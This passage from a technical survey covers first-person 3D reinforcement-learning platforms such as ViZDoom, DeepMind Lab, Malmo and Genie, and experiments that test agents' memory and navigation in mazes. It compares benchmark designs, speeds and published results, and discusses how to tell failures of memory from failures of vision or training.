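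In a first-person view, the agent sees what is in front of it but nothing behind it or around a corner. It also chooses where to look, which the agents in torchlit Breakout could not do. A designer can hide an object by putting it behind a wall, where it stays hidden until the agent goes to look.

Some first-person games require little or no memory, even though they hide part of the world from the agent. In ViZDoom's basic scenario, a monster appears at a random point along the opposite wall, and the agent can only sidestep or shoot. Killing the monster earns 101 points, a missed shot loses 5 and every action loses 1. Kempka and colleagues trained an agent to play this scenario competently when it saw only the latest frame.

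A large world doesn't test navigation if the start, the goal and the layout never change, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Giving every corridor its own colour also weakens the test, because an agent can learn to turn left at the blue wall without keeping track of where it is.

According to *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents in DeepMind Lab and MiniWorld, another 3D platform, often rely on perceptual shortcuts instead of long-term memory. To prevent this, *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) used a DeepMind Lab arena with uniform textures. It also moved the reward to another corner to see whether the agent could adapt.

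Procedural generation is a better safeguard against memorised routes, but it works just as well in two dimensions. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses randomly generated flat mazes in which the agent sees only the 3 by 3 squares around it. These mazes take less than a two-hundredth of the computation needed to run the 3D version. Tao and colleagues turned three of DeepMind Lab's mazes into flat grids, with a view of six squares.

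Richness is the one part of the case that does seem to need a detailed 3D world. Beattie and colleagues argue that a large part of animal and human intelligence may result from the perceptual and physical richness of our surroundings, and might not arise without it. In their announcement, *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (2016), they add that a person who had grown up in a world like Space Invaders or Pac-Man would probably not have achieved much general intelligence. Robots could learn in the real world, but they are expensive and can't learn faster than real time. A detailed virtual world offers some of the same richness and can run faster than real time.

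This is plausible but hard to test. All known animals evolved in the same physical world, so researchers cannot compare it with another to learn which of its features mattered. The argument is also about where intelligence can develop, not how to measure it. Rich scenery can even weaken a navigation test, because it gives the agent more landmarks to recognise.

### Three platforms

Kempka and colleagues compared seven shooting games and chose Doom, a pseudo-3D game from 1993, because it is small, fast and open-source, and its fans had already written good tools for making levels. The agent receives the screen image and can also receive the player's health and ammunition, or a depth image that gives the distance to each point in view. It acts through key presses and mouse movements. Researchers draw a map in a level editor and write the rules and rewards in a scripting language.

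ViZDoom can wait for the agent to choose each action, and in this mode it runs deterministically. If a scenario always started the same way, an agent could therefore succeed by repeating a memorized sequence of actions without looking at the screen, as in the original ALE. The monster's position is random, so the agent benefits from looking for it.

In *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues chose Minecraft, a game about exploring and building in a world made of blocks. They wanted tasks ranging from navigation and survival to collaboration and problem solving. A researcher describes each task, or "mission", in an XML file that sets the terrain, the agent's equipment, the rewards and the conditions for ending. In one mission from Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial*, the agent gains 100 points for reaching a blue block, loses 100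 for touching lava and loses 1 for each command. Commands can be continuous, such as turning at half speed, or discrete, such as moving one block.

In Malmo, the agent can receive video or a list of the blocks around its feet. The tutorial says that the list "arguably constitutes cheating" and says the same of depth images. How much a Minecraft maze tests vision therefore depends on which observations the researcher turns on. Malmo also reuses worlds between missions to save time, so some changes can carry over, and a careless experimenter could test an agent in a world it had already altered.

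DeepMind Lab runs on the engine of Quake III Arena, a shooter from 1999. Kempka and colleagues had rejected this game partly because it had no scripting, but DeepMind added a layer for writing levels in Lua. The agent's body is a floating orb with a swivelling camera. The agent can move, jump, crouch and look around in the same step, and the game pauses until it acts. It receives an image and a reward, and can also receive depth and its own velocity. A simple maze can be written as a plain text file, with an asterisk for each piece of wall and a P for each possible starting point.

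### What DeepMind Lab's levels require

The simplest levels have a fixed map scattered with fruit. Apples earn a small reward and melons a large one, while lemons carry a small penalty. An agent can collect much of the fruit by steering towards what it sees.

In the fixed mazes with a fixed goal, only the starting point changes between episodes. Over thousands of episodes, the agent can learn the layout and the way to the goal and store both in its network, so in a new episode it only has to work out where it is. If every part of the maze looks different, it can do this from a single view, and the memory gap is close to zero. If two corridors look alike, the agent may have to remember how it got there.

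In the second set of fixed mazes, the goal moves in every episode. According to Beattie and colleagues, the best policy first searches for the goal, then uses long-term knowledge of the maze to return to it as quickly as possible from wherever the agent is. The trained network can still store the maze's layout but not the goal's position, so the agent must find the goal and remember where it is within the episode.

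In the third kind of navigation level, an algorithm builds a new maze for each three-minute episode. Within that time, the agent has to learn the layout and the goal's position, then return to the goal as many times as it can. Only general skills, such as how to search a maze efficiently, carry over from training.

How much memory adds to the score depends on the size of the maze. If finding the goal from scratch takes 60 seconds and returning by a known route takes 15, an agent that remembers the route reaches the goal nine times in a three-minute episode, once in the first minute and eight times in the next two. An agent that has to search every time reaches it three times. In a smaller maze, where a search takes only 20 seconds and a return still takes 15, the totals are 11 and nine, and a slightly faster agent with no memory could easily make up the difference. Comparing the first search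 with later returns is therefore more informative about memory than the total score.

Laser tag is closer to ordinary Quake. The agent earns a point each time it reduces a computer-controlled opponent's shield to zero. Beattie and colleagues say that these levels test aiming, planning (anticipating where opponents will go) and strategy (controlling the places where useful equipment appears), but they don't say how much each ability contributes to the score. An agent with excellent aim might win without anticipating anything, and readers couldn't tell that from its score alone.

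Two of the laser-tag levels give the opponents random colours and textures in every episode, so an agent can't learn to recognise them by colour. Ordinary Atari Boxing doesn't randomise its colours, and agents trained on it failed when their own boxer turned red.

### Four kinds of complexity

Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018), in *Unity*, argue that environments must become more complex as agents improve, and they distinguish four kinds of complexity:

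- **Sensory:** how much the agent has to extract from images, sound or text.
- **Physical:** how richly the agent can interact with objects, and how closely the physics resembles the real world's.
- **Task logic:** how hard it is to work out what to do. Go has simple pieces and no physics to speak of, but an enormous number of possible lines of play.
- **Social:** whether there are other agents to communicate, cooperate or compete with.

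They give ALE some credit for its images and for the layered problems in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. But they criticize its simple visuals, unrealistic physics and deterministic games, and they object that only one agent can play and that researchers can't reconfigure the games. Sticky actions had already dealt with determinism, and HackAtari and JAXtari have since made the games much easier to alter.

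DeepMind Lab was meant to fix ALE's shortcomings, but Juliani and colleagues find it limited too. Its graphics and physics come from a decades-old engine, so it still differs greatly from the physical world, and it gives agents only a first-person view. They make similar criticisms of ViZDoom, and object to Malmo's blocky graphics and rudimentary physics. They classify all three as "domain-specific" platforms, and only the Unity game engine, with its toolkit for training agents, as "general". Juliani and colleagues work for the company that makes Unity, though they accept that other modern engines, such as Unreal, could serve the same purpose with suitable tools.

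Their points about old engines are fair, but none of the four kinds of complexity directly concerns what the agent can't see. The corridor with the red or green signal would rank low on all four but still requires memory. Unity's examples include nearly the same puzzle in 3D, called Hallway, in which the agent finds a coloured block, remembers the colour and walks to the matching target. Photorealistic walls would make Hallway harder to learn, but the agent would still have to remember only one colour.

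### The cost in speed

Learning agents need a lot of practice, so the speed of an environment limits how many experiments a researcher can run. The table gives the speeds developers reported and how long one copy of each environment would take to produce 200 million frames, the usual amount of training on Atari. These times exclude the time the agent spends learning.

| Environment | Frames per second | Time for 200 million frames |
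|---|---|---|
| ALE | up to 6,000 | 9 hours |
| ViZDoom, low resolution, one processor core | nearly 7,000 | 8 hours |
| DeepMind Lab maze, 84 by 84 pixels, graphics card | 997 | 2.3 days |
| DeepMind Lab maze, 84 by 84 pixels, no graphics card | 200 | 11.6 days |

The developers used different computers, so the comparison is rough, but ViZDoom's speed shows that a first-person view need not be slow. DeepMind Lab is probably slower mostly because its graphics and physics are more detailed. Without a graphics card, it slowed to 27 frames a second at 320 by 240 pixels. Malmo has a different practical limitation, since it needs a computer with a desktop environment because Minecraft has to open and draw real windows, according to Microsoft's *Project Malmo Documentation*.

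An environment's speed matters less when updating the agent takes much longer than running the environment. Kempka and colleagues note that drawing a frame at low resolution takes negligible time compared with updating any reasonably complex neural network. Researchers can also run many copies of an environment at once if they can pay for the computers.

Tao and Konidaris (2026), in *JAXenstein*, give up detail to gain speed. They rebuilt several ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab tasks using the method that drew the walls in the 1992 game Wolfenstein 3D. For each column of the image, the program follows a line of sight until it hits a wall, and draws closer walls taller. JAXenstein runs about six times as fast as ViZDoom on one processor core, or about three times as fast if ViZDoom doesn't have to shrink its images. The world has to be a flat grid of tiles, so there are no stairs, jumps or differences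 in height. The mazes need none of these, and their layouts and goals can stay the same.

### Designer bias and mixed abilities

The 3D platforms bring back the experimenter's bias that Bellemare and colleagues had hoped to avoid by using commercial games. Kempka and colleagues present it as an advantage that researchers can create scenarios whose difficulty matches the algorithm being tested. This helps during development, but a good score then depends partly on the choice of scenario. DeepMind wrote the original DeepMind Lab levels and had already used early versions of the platform to develop its own agents.

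The bias is stronger in some tasks than in others. The laser-tag levels approximate a game that id Software designed for people, and DeepMind took the ideas for some other tasks from neuroscience experiments. Neither id Software nor the experiments' designers had learning algorithms in mind. The mazes are more susceptible to the bias, but they are simple enough for a reader to work out what the best policy needs, which is very hard to do for a commercial game.

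A separate objection is that these worlds test many abilities at once. Beattie and colleagues list 3D vision, fine motor control, navigation, planning, strategy, timing and autonomous exploration, and describe the combination as a significant challenge for the field. The combination also makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose a task requires four independent abilities and an agent uses each one successfully 80% of the time. It succeeds in about 41% of episodes (0.8⁴). An agent with three perfect abilities and a fourth that succeeds only 41% of the time would have the same success rate.

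Tao and Konidaris ran into this difficulty when they trained a recurrent agent with three different exploration methods. All three versions did poorly on the easiest of the DeepMind Lab mazes. Tao and Konidaris conclude that agents need better memory and exploration in first-person environments. But all three versions had the same kind of recurrent network, so we can't tell from the experiment whether memory limited their performance.

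DeepMind Lab helps narrow down why an agent fails, because each fixed maze comes in two versions, one with a fixed goal and one with a moving goal. Both versions have the same images, controls and layout, so if an agent does well with the fixed goal and badly with the moving one, poor vision or clumsy steering probably isn't the cause. The agent probably has trouble finding the goal or remembering where it was, and telling which would take another test.

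### The platforms in 2025 and 2026

ViZDoom is the most active of the three. SourceForge lists version 1.3.0, released in early 2026, and researchers still choose it for new work. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) justifies using it with much the same argument made in 2016, that Atari games are unrealistic, two-dimensional and shown in third person. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses ViZDoom to study how agents interpret images.

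DeepMind Lab is still in use but no longer seems to be actively developed. The software index ecosyste.ms lists the last change to its code as January 2023. Researchers have to build it from source, and according to Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Lab* page, doing so on anything but Linux will probably require editing the build files. Its mazes are also used outside the original engine, in both Tao and Konidaris's fast 3D version and the flat grids.

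Malmo is now used mostly as part of other software. MOSAIC's *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)* page describes a newer toolkit that includes 13 Malmo environments but runs them on Minecraft 1.11.2, a version from 2016. MineDojo, a large set of Minecraft tasks, is also built on Malmo. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) used 50 MineDojo tasks to test an agent based on Google's Gemini model.

SIMA 2 trains mainly on commercial 3D games, such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, along with a few research environments. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. This is close to the move to newer games that Bellemare and colleagues proposed, and it restores some of the independence from researchers that purpose-built levels lack. The independence is only partial because researchers or other AI models choose SIMA 2's instructions, such as "Go near the raw food silo", and decide what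 counts as success.

The newest alternative, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), uses a learned model instead of a conventional game engine. It generates a world from a written description and draws each frame in response to what the user or agent does. A researcher can therefore get a new forest or city street without building one, which takes procedural generation much further than rearranging the walls of a maze. But Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, so a single session would need about 96 days to produce 200 million frames.

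Scoring is also harder in a generated world. DeepMind Lab's engine tracks the exact positions of the agent and the goal, but Genie 3 provides no such record. SIMA Team had a Gemini model score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. They adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of examples. Even so, the agent and the model that scores it come from the same family and may make the same mistakes.

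For memory tests, the bigger problem is that parts of the world can change while the agent is elsewhere. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, but that its visual memory goes back only about one minute. If an agent passes a red door and returns two minutes later, the door may be blue, and an agent that correctly remembers a red door may walk past it. In DeepMind Lab, the engine stores the map, so the door would stay red.

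Google opened the next version, Genie 4, to subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Its sessions last about two minutes, twice the previous limit (gen-ai.news, *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences*, 2026), but that is still shorter than one episode in DeepMind Lab's random mazes. Researchers have started to build benchmarks for generated worlds, including *WBench* (2026), which evaluates interactive video models over several turns. Before testing whether an agent can remember something for two minutes, a researcher would have to check that the generated world stays consistent for that long.

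## Experiments on memory and navigation in 3D worlds

Researchers who can edit a 3D world can design it so that the outcome depends on one ability. The clearest memory experiment of this kind used Minecraft.

### A coloured signal in Minecraft

Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues (2016), in *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft*, turned the idealised corridor into a first-person maze shaped like a capital I. An indicator block at the top is yellow or green with equal probability. A corridor leads from it to a crossbar with a red block at one end and a blue block at the other. When the indicator is yellow, the agent gains 1 point for reaching the red block and loses 1 for reaching the blue block, and these rewards are swapped when it is green. The agent also loses 0.04 points per step.

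The agent sees an image of 32 by 32 pixels. It can turn by 90 degrees, tilt its view, or move one block forwards or backwards. It starts beside the indicator but faces a random direction, so it may have to turn to see the colour.

Oh and colleagues trained five agents, which received the last 12 frames as input, on corridors 5, 7 and 9 blocks long. An agent that walks nine blocks with few detours still has the indicator in its input when it reaches the crossbar. They then tested the agents on corridors of up to 40 blocks.

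DQN takes the 12 frames as a stack. DRQN, Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent version, passes them through an LSTM. The other three agents were new. They store recent observations and retrieve them by attention, which searches a memory by similarity:

1. For each recent observation i, the agent stores a key kᵢ, used for searching, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content.
2. At each step, it computes a query h, which represents what it needs now.
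3. It gives each stored observation the weight pᵢ = exp(h · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · kⱼ), so the weights add up to 1 and the best matches get the most.
4. It retrieves the weighted sum Σ pᵢvᵢ and uses it to choose an action.

If the query scores 5 against the indicator's key and 0 against ten others, the indicator gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 0.94. With 48 others, the weight falls to 0.76, so a search that works in a short memory can become less precise in a long one.

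MQN forms its queries from the current frame alone, and RMQN forms them with an LSTM. FRMQN also feeds what it retrieved at the previous step into its LSTM, so it can refine its queries over time.

### Results by corridor length

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent reached the correct block. An agent that always reaches a block but guesses which one scores 50%.

| Corridor length | DQN | DRQN | MQN | RMQN | FRMQN |
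|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (trained) | 99.3 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| 9 (trained) | 99.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 87.5 | 99.6 |
| 15 | 50.7 | 83.3 | 96.7 | 89.8 | 97.4 |
| 20 | 48.3 | 63.6 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| 30 | 48.6 | 60.5 | 97.9 | 87.1 | 98.1 |
| 40 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 89.0 |

DQN scored slightly higher than MQN at all three training corridor lengths, so a benchmark with only those corridors would have ranked the agents as near equals. In 15-block corridors, which were not used in training, MQN was right 96.7% of the time, while DQN did no better than chance.

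DQN's performance collapses because its input covers only the 12 most recent frames. By the end of a 15-block corridor, those frames no longer include the indicator, and more training on short corridors could not have changed that. DQN also did not need to learn to store the indicator's colour in its posture, because 12 frames were enough in training.

DRQN has no such cut-off, and its score declined more gradually. Its training never required it to remember the colour for more than about a dozen steps, so the long corridors tested whether it could remember for longer than training had required. LSTM agents that Ni and colleagues trained directly on longer T-mazes did much better, which suggests that DRQN's decline came more from its short training corridors than from a basic limit of LSTMs.

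The comparison was not quite even. In the tests on new lengths, every agent except DQN received its 50 most recent frames, and the attention agents could search 49 stored observations. A 40-block walk with a few turns nearly fills that memory, which may be why FRMQN fell from 94.8% at 35 blocks to 89.0% at 40. Oh and colleagues also used performance on the unseen maps to choose the ten best sets of network weights from each run, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

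They also checked what FRMQN retrieved from memory. It put little weight on the indicator while walking, then focused on it at the end of the corridor, where it had to choose a block. MQN and RMQN focused less precisely on the indicator and chose the wrong block more often in long corridors.

### Comparing patterns and searching new mazes

In the I-maze, the agent must remember which of two colours it saw. In a harder task, the agent sees two rooms with coloured 3 by 3 patterns and must go to the blue block if the patterns match and the red block if they differ. Oh and colleagues trained agents on 500 maps and tested them on another 500 with mostly different patterns.

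| Agent | Correct on training maps | Correct on unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| DRQN | 49.7% | 49.2% |
| MQN | 99.0% | 69.3% |
| RMQN | 82.5% | 62.3% |
| FRMQN | 100.0% | 91.8% |

All five agents worked from their last ten frames. FRMQN was always right on the training maps, so ten frames were enough to find the answer, and DQN's low score probably wasn't due to too short a memory. Oh and colleagues suspect that ordinary networks have trouble comparing two patterns seen at different times. MQN did little better than DQN on new patterns, so it seems to have memorised the training ones.

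Another set of tasks used randomly generated mazes, with 1,000 for training, 1,000 new ones of the same sizes and 1,000 larger ones. When the agent only had to find a blue block and avoid a red one, DQN did about as well as the best memory agents. On the larger mazes, DQN succeeded 70.0% of the time and FRMQN 69.0%.

When an indicator determined which block was correct, DQN succeeded in 49.4% of the larger mazes and FRMQN in 63.4%. This difference came almost entirely from choosing the right block. DQN reached one of the two blocks in 81.0% of episodes and FRMQN in 80.6%, so they were equally good at searching. Of the blocks they reached, 61% were correct for DQN and 79% for FRMQN. Reporting wrong choices separately from failures to arrive therefore distinguishes memory from search in a way that a single success rate cannot. (FRMQN again had more frames in these tests, 30 to DQN's ten.)

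These mazes still don't test whether an agent remembers a route. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) points out that an episode ends as soon as the agent collects its goal. The agent has to remember which colour to seek, but it never has to find its way back to a place.

### Fixed mazes and moving goals

Some first-person navigation tasks require almost no memory. In ViZDoom's My Way Home, the agent starts in a random room of a fixed maze and must reach an item that never moves. In *Regret Minimization for Partially Observable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Keutzer and Levine, 2017), a non-recurrent network that took four frames as input came close to the maximum score within a million steps.

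ViZDoom can also support harder tests. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) uses a scenario that places the walls and four items at random in every episode. The agent must collect the items in a set order, and taking one too early ends the episode. The agent therefore benefits from remembering which items it has collected and where it saw the others. *DRLViz* displays the 128 numbers in the agent's recurrent memory, so a researcher can see which ones change as an item comes into view.

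The best-known navigation study of the period, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), trained agents in a small and a large DeepMind Lab maze, each with either a fixed or a moving goal. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and sent the agent to a new random starting point, so it could score again by returning. Apples were worth 1 point and strawberries 2.

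They compared a memoryless agent, an agent with an LSTM, and several versions of a navigation agent with two LSTMs. The navigation agent also received its own velocity, last action and last reward. Its best version also learned to predict the distance to the surfaces in view. The table gives scores as percentages of a professional game player's, averaged over the best five of 64 runs. The times, in seconds, come from that version's single best agent in each maze.

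| Maze | Memoryless | LSTM | Navigation agent | Its time to first goal | Its time to later goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 83% | 103% | 125% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Large, fixed goal | 47% | 91% | 116% | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Small, moving goal | 57.5% | 61.3% | 91% | 14.0 | 7.1 |
| Large, moving goal | 40.1% | 32.6% | 59% | 15.4 | 15.0 |

In the small maze with a fixed goal, the memoryless agent scored 83% of the human's total. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a suitable reaction to each view, or learned to follow walls. The navigation agent scored higher, but its later trips were hardly faster than its first, as we would expect if it already knew where the goal was.

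The times for the small maze with a moving goal are much better evidence of memory. The agent took 14.0 seconds to find the goal the first time and half as long to return to it. In an I-shaped maze that hid the goal in one of four alcoves, an LSTM agent's time fell from 15.3 seconds on the first visit to 3.2 on later visits, while the memoryless agent's time hardly changed, from 9.3 seconds to 9.0.

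In the large maze with a moving goal, no agent returned to the goal faster than it had first reached it. The memoryless agent also outscored the LSTM agent. The navigation agent's times give no evidence that it remembered where the goal was, even though its score of 59% would look like respectable navigation on a leaderboard.

### Had the agents learned routes, or how to find them?

Each of these agents had trained and been tested on a single maze layout, so it might have learned that layout without learning how to find its way around a new one. Dhiman and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the navigation agent and 1,100 generated mazes, using 1,000 for training and holding back 100.

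They used two measures. If an agent reaches the goal N times in an episode, first at step τ₁ and last at step τ_N, its latency ratio is

(N − 1)τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁).

The first measure divides the time the agent takes to first find the goal by the average time of its later trips. An agent that first arrives at step 300 and has returned four times by step 900 averages 150 steps per later trip, so its ratio is 300 / 150 = 2. A ratio near 1 means that having found the goal didn't help the agent return faster. The second measure divides the distance travelled on later trips by the approximate shortest distance, so the ideal is 1.

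Dhiman and colleagues then changed more and more of the task:

| Start | Goal | Maze | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Close to the shortest path |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Close to the shortest path |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Faster after finding the goal, but by indirect routes |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Faster after finding the goal, but by indirect routes |
| Random | Random | Random | No faster after finding the goal |

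Rewards on unseen mazes rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off. Dhiman and colleagues think the agents had learned a general search strategy, and that 100 mazes gave enough variety to learn it. The researchers also put agents trained on 1,000 mazes into a simple square loop with two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time and tended to set off in whichever direction they were facing.

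So these agents had learned routes through particular mazes and a way of searching that also worked in others. But the latency ratio was still close to 1 when Dhiman and colleagues tested agents on ten of the 1,000 mazes they had been trained on, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. With that many layouts, the agents apparently didn't store each one in their weights or learn to build up a memory of the current one.

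This result concerns a single design from 2016. Mirowski and colleagues themselves expected procedurally generated mazes to challenge their agents, because the LSTMs had limited memory capacity.

Another way to find out why an agent gets lost is to give it a map. It then doesn't have to remember the layout, so if it still gets lost, the cause is something else, perhaps difficulty working out where it is on the map. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gave an agent a map in DeepMind Lab, training it on 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares and testing it on 900 others of up to 21 by 21. *Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps* (2024) did something similar with 20 unseen layouts.

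### Memory Maze and its human player

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) designed the benchmark in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* to combine a new layout in every episode with a heavy demand on memory. They criticized earlier tests on the grounds that DeepMind Lab's background skyline makes it trivial for an agent to work out its location, T-mazes require an agent to remember only one bit, and other tests start the agent so far from the goal that poor exploration can keep it from learning anything.

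In Memory Maze, the agent sees a first-person view with a coloured border and earns a point for touching the object of that colour. The border then changes to the colour of another object. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers them can go straight to each new target. The agent sometimes starts close to the right object, which gives it early rewards to learn from.

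The smallest maze is 9 by 9 squares and has three objects, and its episodes last about four minutes. The largest is 15 by 15, with six objects and nine rooms, and its episodes last about 17 minutes.

| | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, with full map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, blank memory in training | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
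| Dreamer, memory carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |

Both Dreamer rows use DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3, and differ only in training. Normally, Dreamer learns from snippets of 48 steps and starts each one with an empty memory. With the improved training, the memory at the end of one snippet carries over to the next.

The human baseline comes from one experienced player of first-person games, who played ten recorded episodes at each maze size. The player collected objects slowly at first and faster later, which is good evidence that remembering the maze helps. But the score also depends on steering, so an agent could beat the human by taking corners more efficiently without remembering more. On the smallest maze, the agents also have little room left to improve.

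Pasukonis and colleagues also tested whether memory was limiting the agents' performance. They also trained Dreamer to predict the location of every object, including those out of view. Its score rose from 21.4 to 37.3 on the 13×13 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 on the largest. They conclude that memory was the bottleneck, which is plausible, but the extra training may also have taught the agent to recognise objects and judge distances better.

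Pasukonis and colleagues also tested the memory more directly by training a separate network to read the positions of the walls from the internal state of Dreamer's world model. In the small maze, the network got 94.0% of squares right, compared with 84.1% for a model without memory. In the large maze, the figures were 80.5% and 78.7%, so Dreamer's model had retained very little of the layout beyond what it could currently see.

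The study included no memoryless agent, so we don't know how many of IMPALA's 17.7 points in the largest maze it could have earned without memory, by searching from scratch each time.

### The best recent results

Agents have since passed the human score on three of the four Memory Maze sizes. R2I, from *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024), did so by replacing DreamerV3's recurrent network with a state space model, a type of network designed to preserve information over very long sequences. The paper's abstract calls R2I's performance in Memory Maze superhuman, but the agent still scored below the human on the 15×15 maze.

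The highest scores come from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026. Its method, TT-MBRL, keeps training the agent's world model during the test episode on a mix of what the agent has just seen and older training data. It resets the weights to their original values at the start of the next episode. With TT-MBRL, R2I scored 63.0 on the 13×13 maze, above the human's 55.5, and 54.1 on the largest maze, or 80% of the human score.

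TT-MBRL stores the current maze in the network's weights, which makes it harder to separate what an agent has learned from what it remembers. The stored information still counts as memory because it comes from the current episode. A control experiment on a flat version of the largest maze supports this interpretation. Extra training on old data alone left R2I's score almost unchanged (171.6 and 171.7), while adding data from the current episode raised it to 244.3.

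Newer navigation tests often use realistic buildings and language-model agents, and their scores are harder to interpret. *VLingNav* (2026) reports that its agent found the requested type of object in 58.9% of episodes on MP3D, a benchmark that favours long searches. Weighted by route efficiency, the score was 26.5%, so in successful episodes the shortest path was on average 45% as long as the agent's path. The paper attributes the result to robust exploration and memory, but the agent has to find an object only once, so good visual recognition and a sensible search could account for much of the score.

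Measured ability also depends on how success is defined. In *Lost on Campus* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B got within 2.5 metres of its goal in 9.9% of 1,500 cases, and within 5 metres in 34.1%. When the goal was 5 to 10 metres away at the start, the rates were 18.1% and 59.5%. The looser threshold more than triples the success rate, and some of the successes it counts required very little travel.

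### Poor memory, poor vision or too little training

An agent can fail in one of these mazes for several reasons, including too little training. On the 15×15 Memory Maze, R2I scored 20.3 after 100 million steps and 42.0 after 400 million, with the same design. The lower score therefore reflected incomplete learning as well as any limit on its memory. *Memo* (2025) likewise reports that agents that repeatedly summarise their past can eventually do reasonably well on long tasks, but often need much more training.

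Vision also affects scores. After 100 million steps, R2I reached 85% of the human score on the largest flat maze, which it sees from above, compared with 30% on the 3D one. The layouts make similar demands on memory, so much of the gap probably came from the difficulty of interpreting the 3D view. But the flat version also has simpler movement, and the agent collects far more rewards per episode, which makes learning easier.

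Landmarks can change the result even when the layout stays the same. *VeriWorld* (2026) tested general-purpose models in a small first-person maze, giving them images and a written log of their positions. A Gemini model passed every run when the walls had a checkerboard of three materials, but only half of the runs when the walls alternated between two materials.

The learning algorithm can also matter. Jin and colleagues covered the centre of the screen in a Doom corridor, hiding the nearest monsters. Deep Q-learning performed worse, while their own method was relatively unaffected, although both used non-recurrent networks and a history of four frames.

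Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, came closest to separating these causes. They first trained a vision system to detect landmarks and track the agent's movement, and stored the landmarks' positions in an explicit memory. DreamerV3-based agents then trained in the 13×13 Memory Maze for one million steps, all with the same remembered positions as part of their input. The agent that used the positions only as input scored 14.2, and the one that also used them to choose actions and predict rewards while imagining future moves scored 30.4. The agent therefore had to learn how to use the right information as well as have it in memory.

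R2I was given the same kind of help, one part at a time. After three million steps, it scored 6.7 on its own, 6.1 with the vision system, and 9.4 with the vision system and the stored positions. These are averages of three runs, so the small differences may be noise. In the TT-MBRL study, ordinary R2I scored 45.9 on the same size of maze after 100 million steps, which suggests that its low scores at three million steps were due more to too little training than to limits in its vision or memory.

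## Small diagnostic tasks: does a memory test need three dimensions?

A low score in a 3D maze can result from poor vision, poor memory or too little training, and it takes several expensive experiments to tell them apart. Leaving out the 3D scenery is cheaper. Researchers can do this because the move from Atari to first-person worlds combined two separate changes. It added a third dimension, and it hid part of the world from the agent. Either can occur without the other:

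| | The agent sees all it needs | Something important is out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, or no space at all | Go, Pong with four screens | Battleship, flickering Pong, many card games |
| Three-dimensional | Simulated robots that receive every joint's position and speed | ViZDoom, DeepMind Lab, Memory Maze |

An agent that always sees the full state doesn't need memory, whether its world has two dimensions or three. Only the environments in the right-hand column can require memory, and not all of them do.

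Caselles-Dupré, Annabi and colleagues (2018) built *Flatland*, a two-dimensional world that the agent sees from its own position as a single line of coloured pixels. In their test, the agent moved around a room with four obstacles, gaining 10 points for each orange fruit and losing 10 for each purple poison. Much of the room was out of view at any moment, but three kinds of agent without memory still learned the task, and the best came close to the human score of about 300. They could do well by reacting only to what they could see.

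Those agents needed about 200,000 training steps, whereas agents in a similar ViZDoom task needed about 20 million. The tasks were not identical, but the simpler images in the first probably explain much of the difference.

### Remembering one bit

A memory test doesn't need a spatial environment. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of small experiments that each focus on one or a few abilities. Most of them vary one source of difficulty in steps, so a researcher can see where an agent starts to fail.

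In the "memory length" experiment, a simplified version of the corridor with a coloured signal, the agent observes two numbers at each step. The first is the signal, which is +1 or −1 at random on the first step and 0 afterwards. The second is the fraction of the episode that has passed. On the last of N steps, the agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the signal and loses 1 otherwise. Its earlier actions have no effect, so it can't record the signal in its position.

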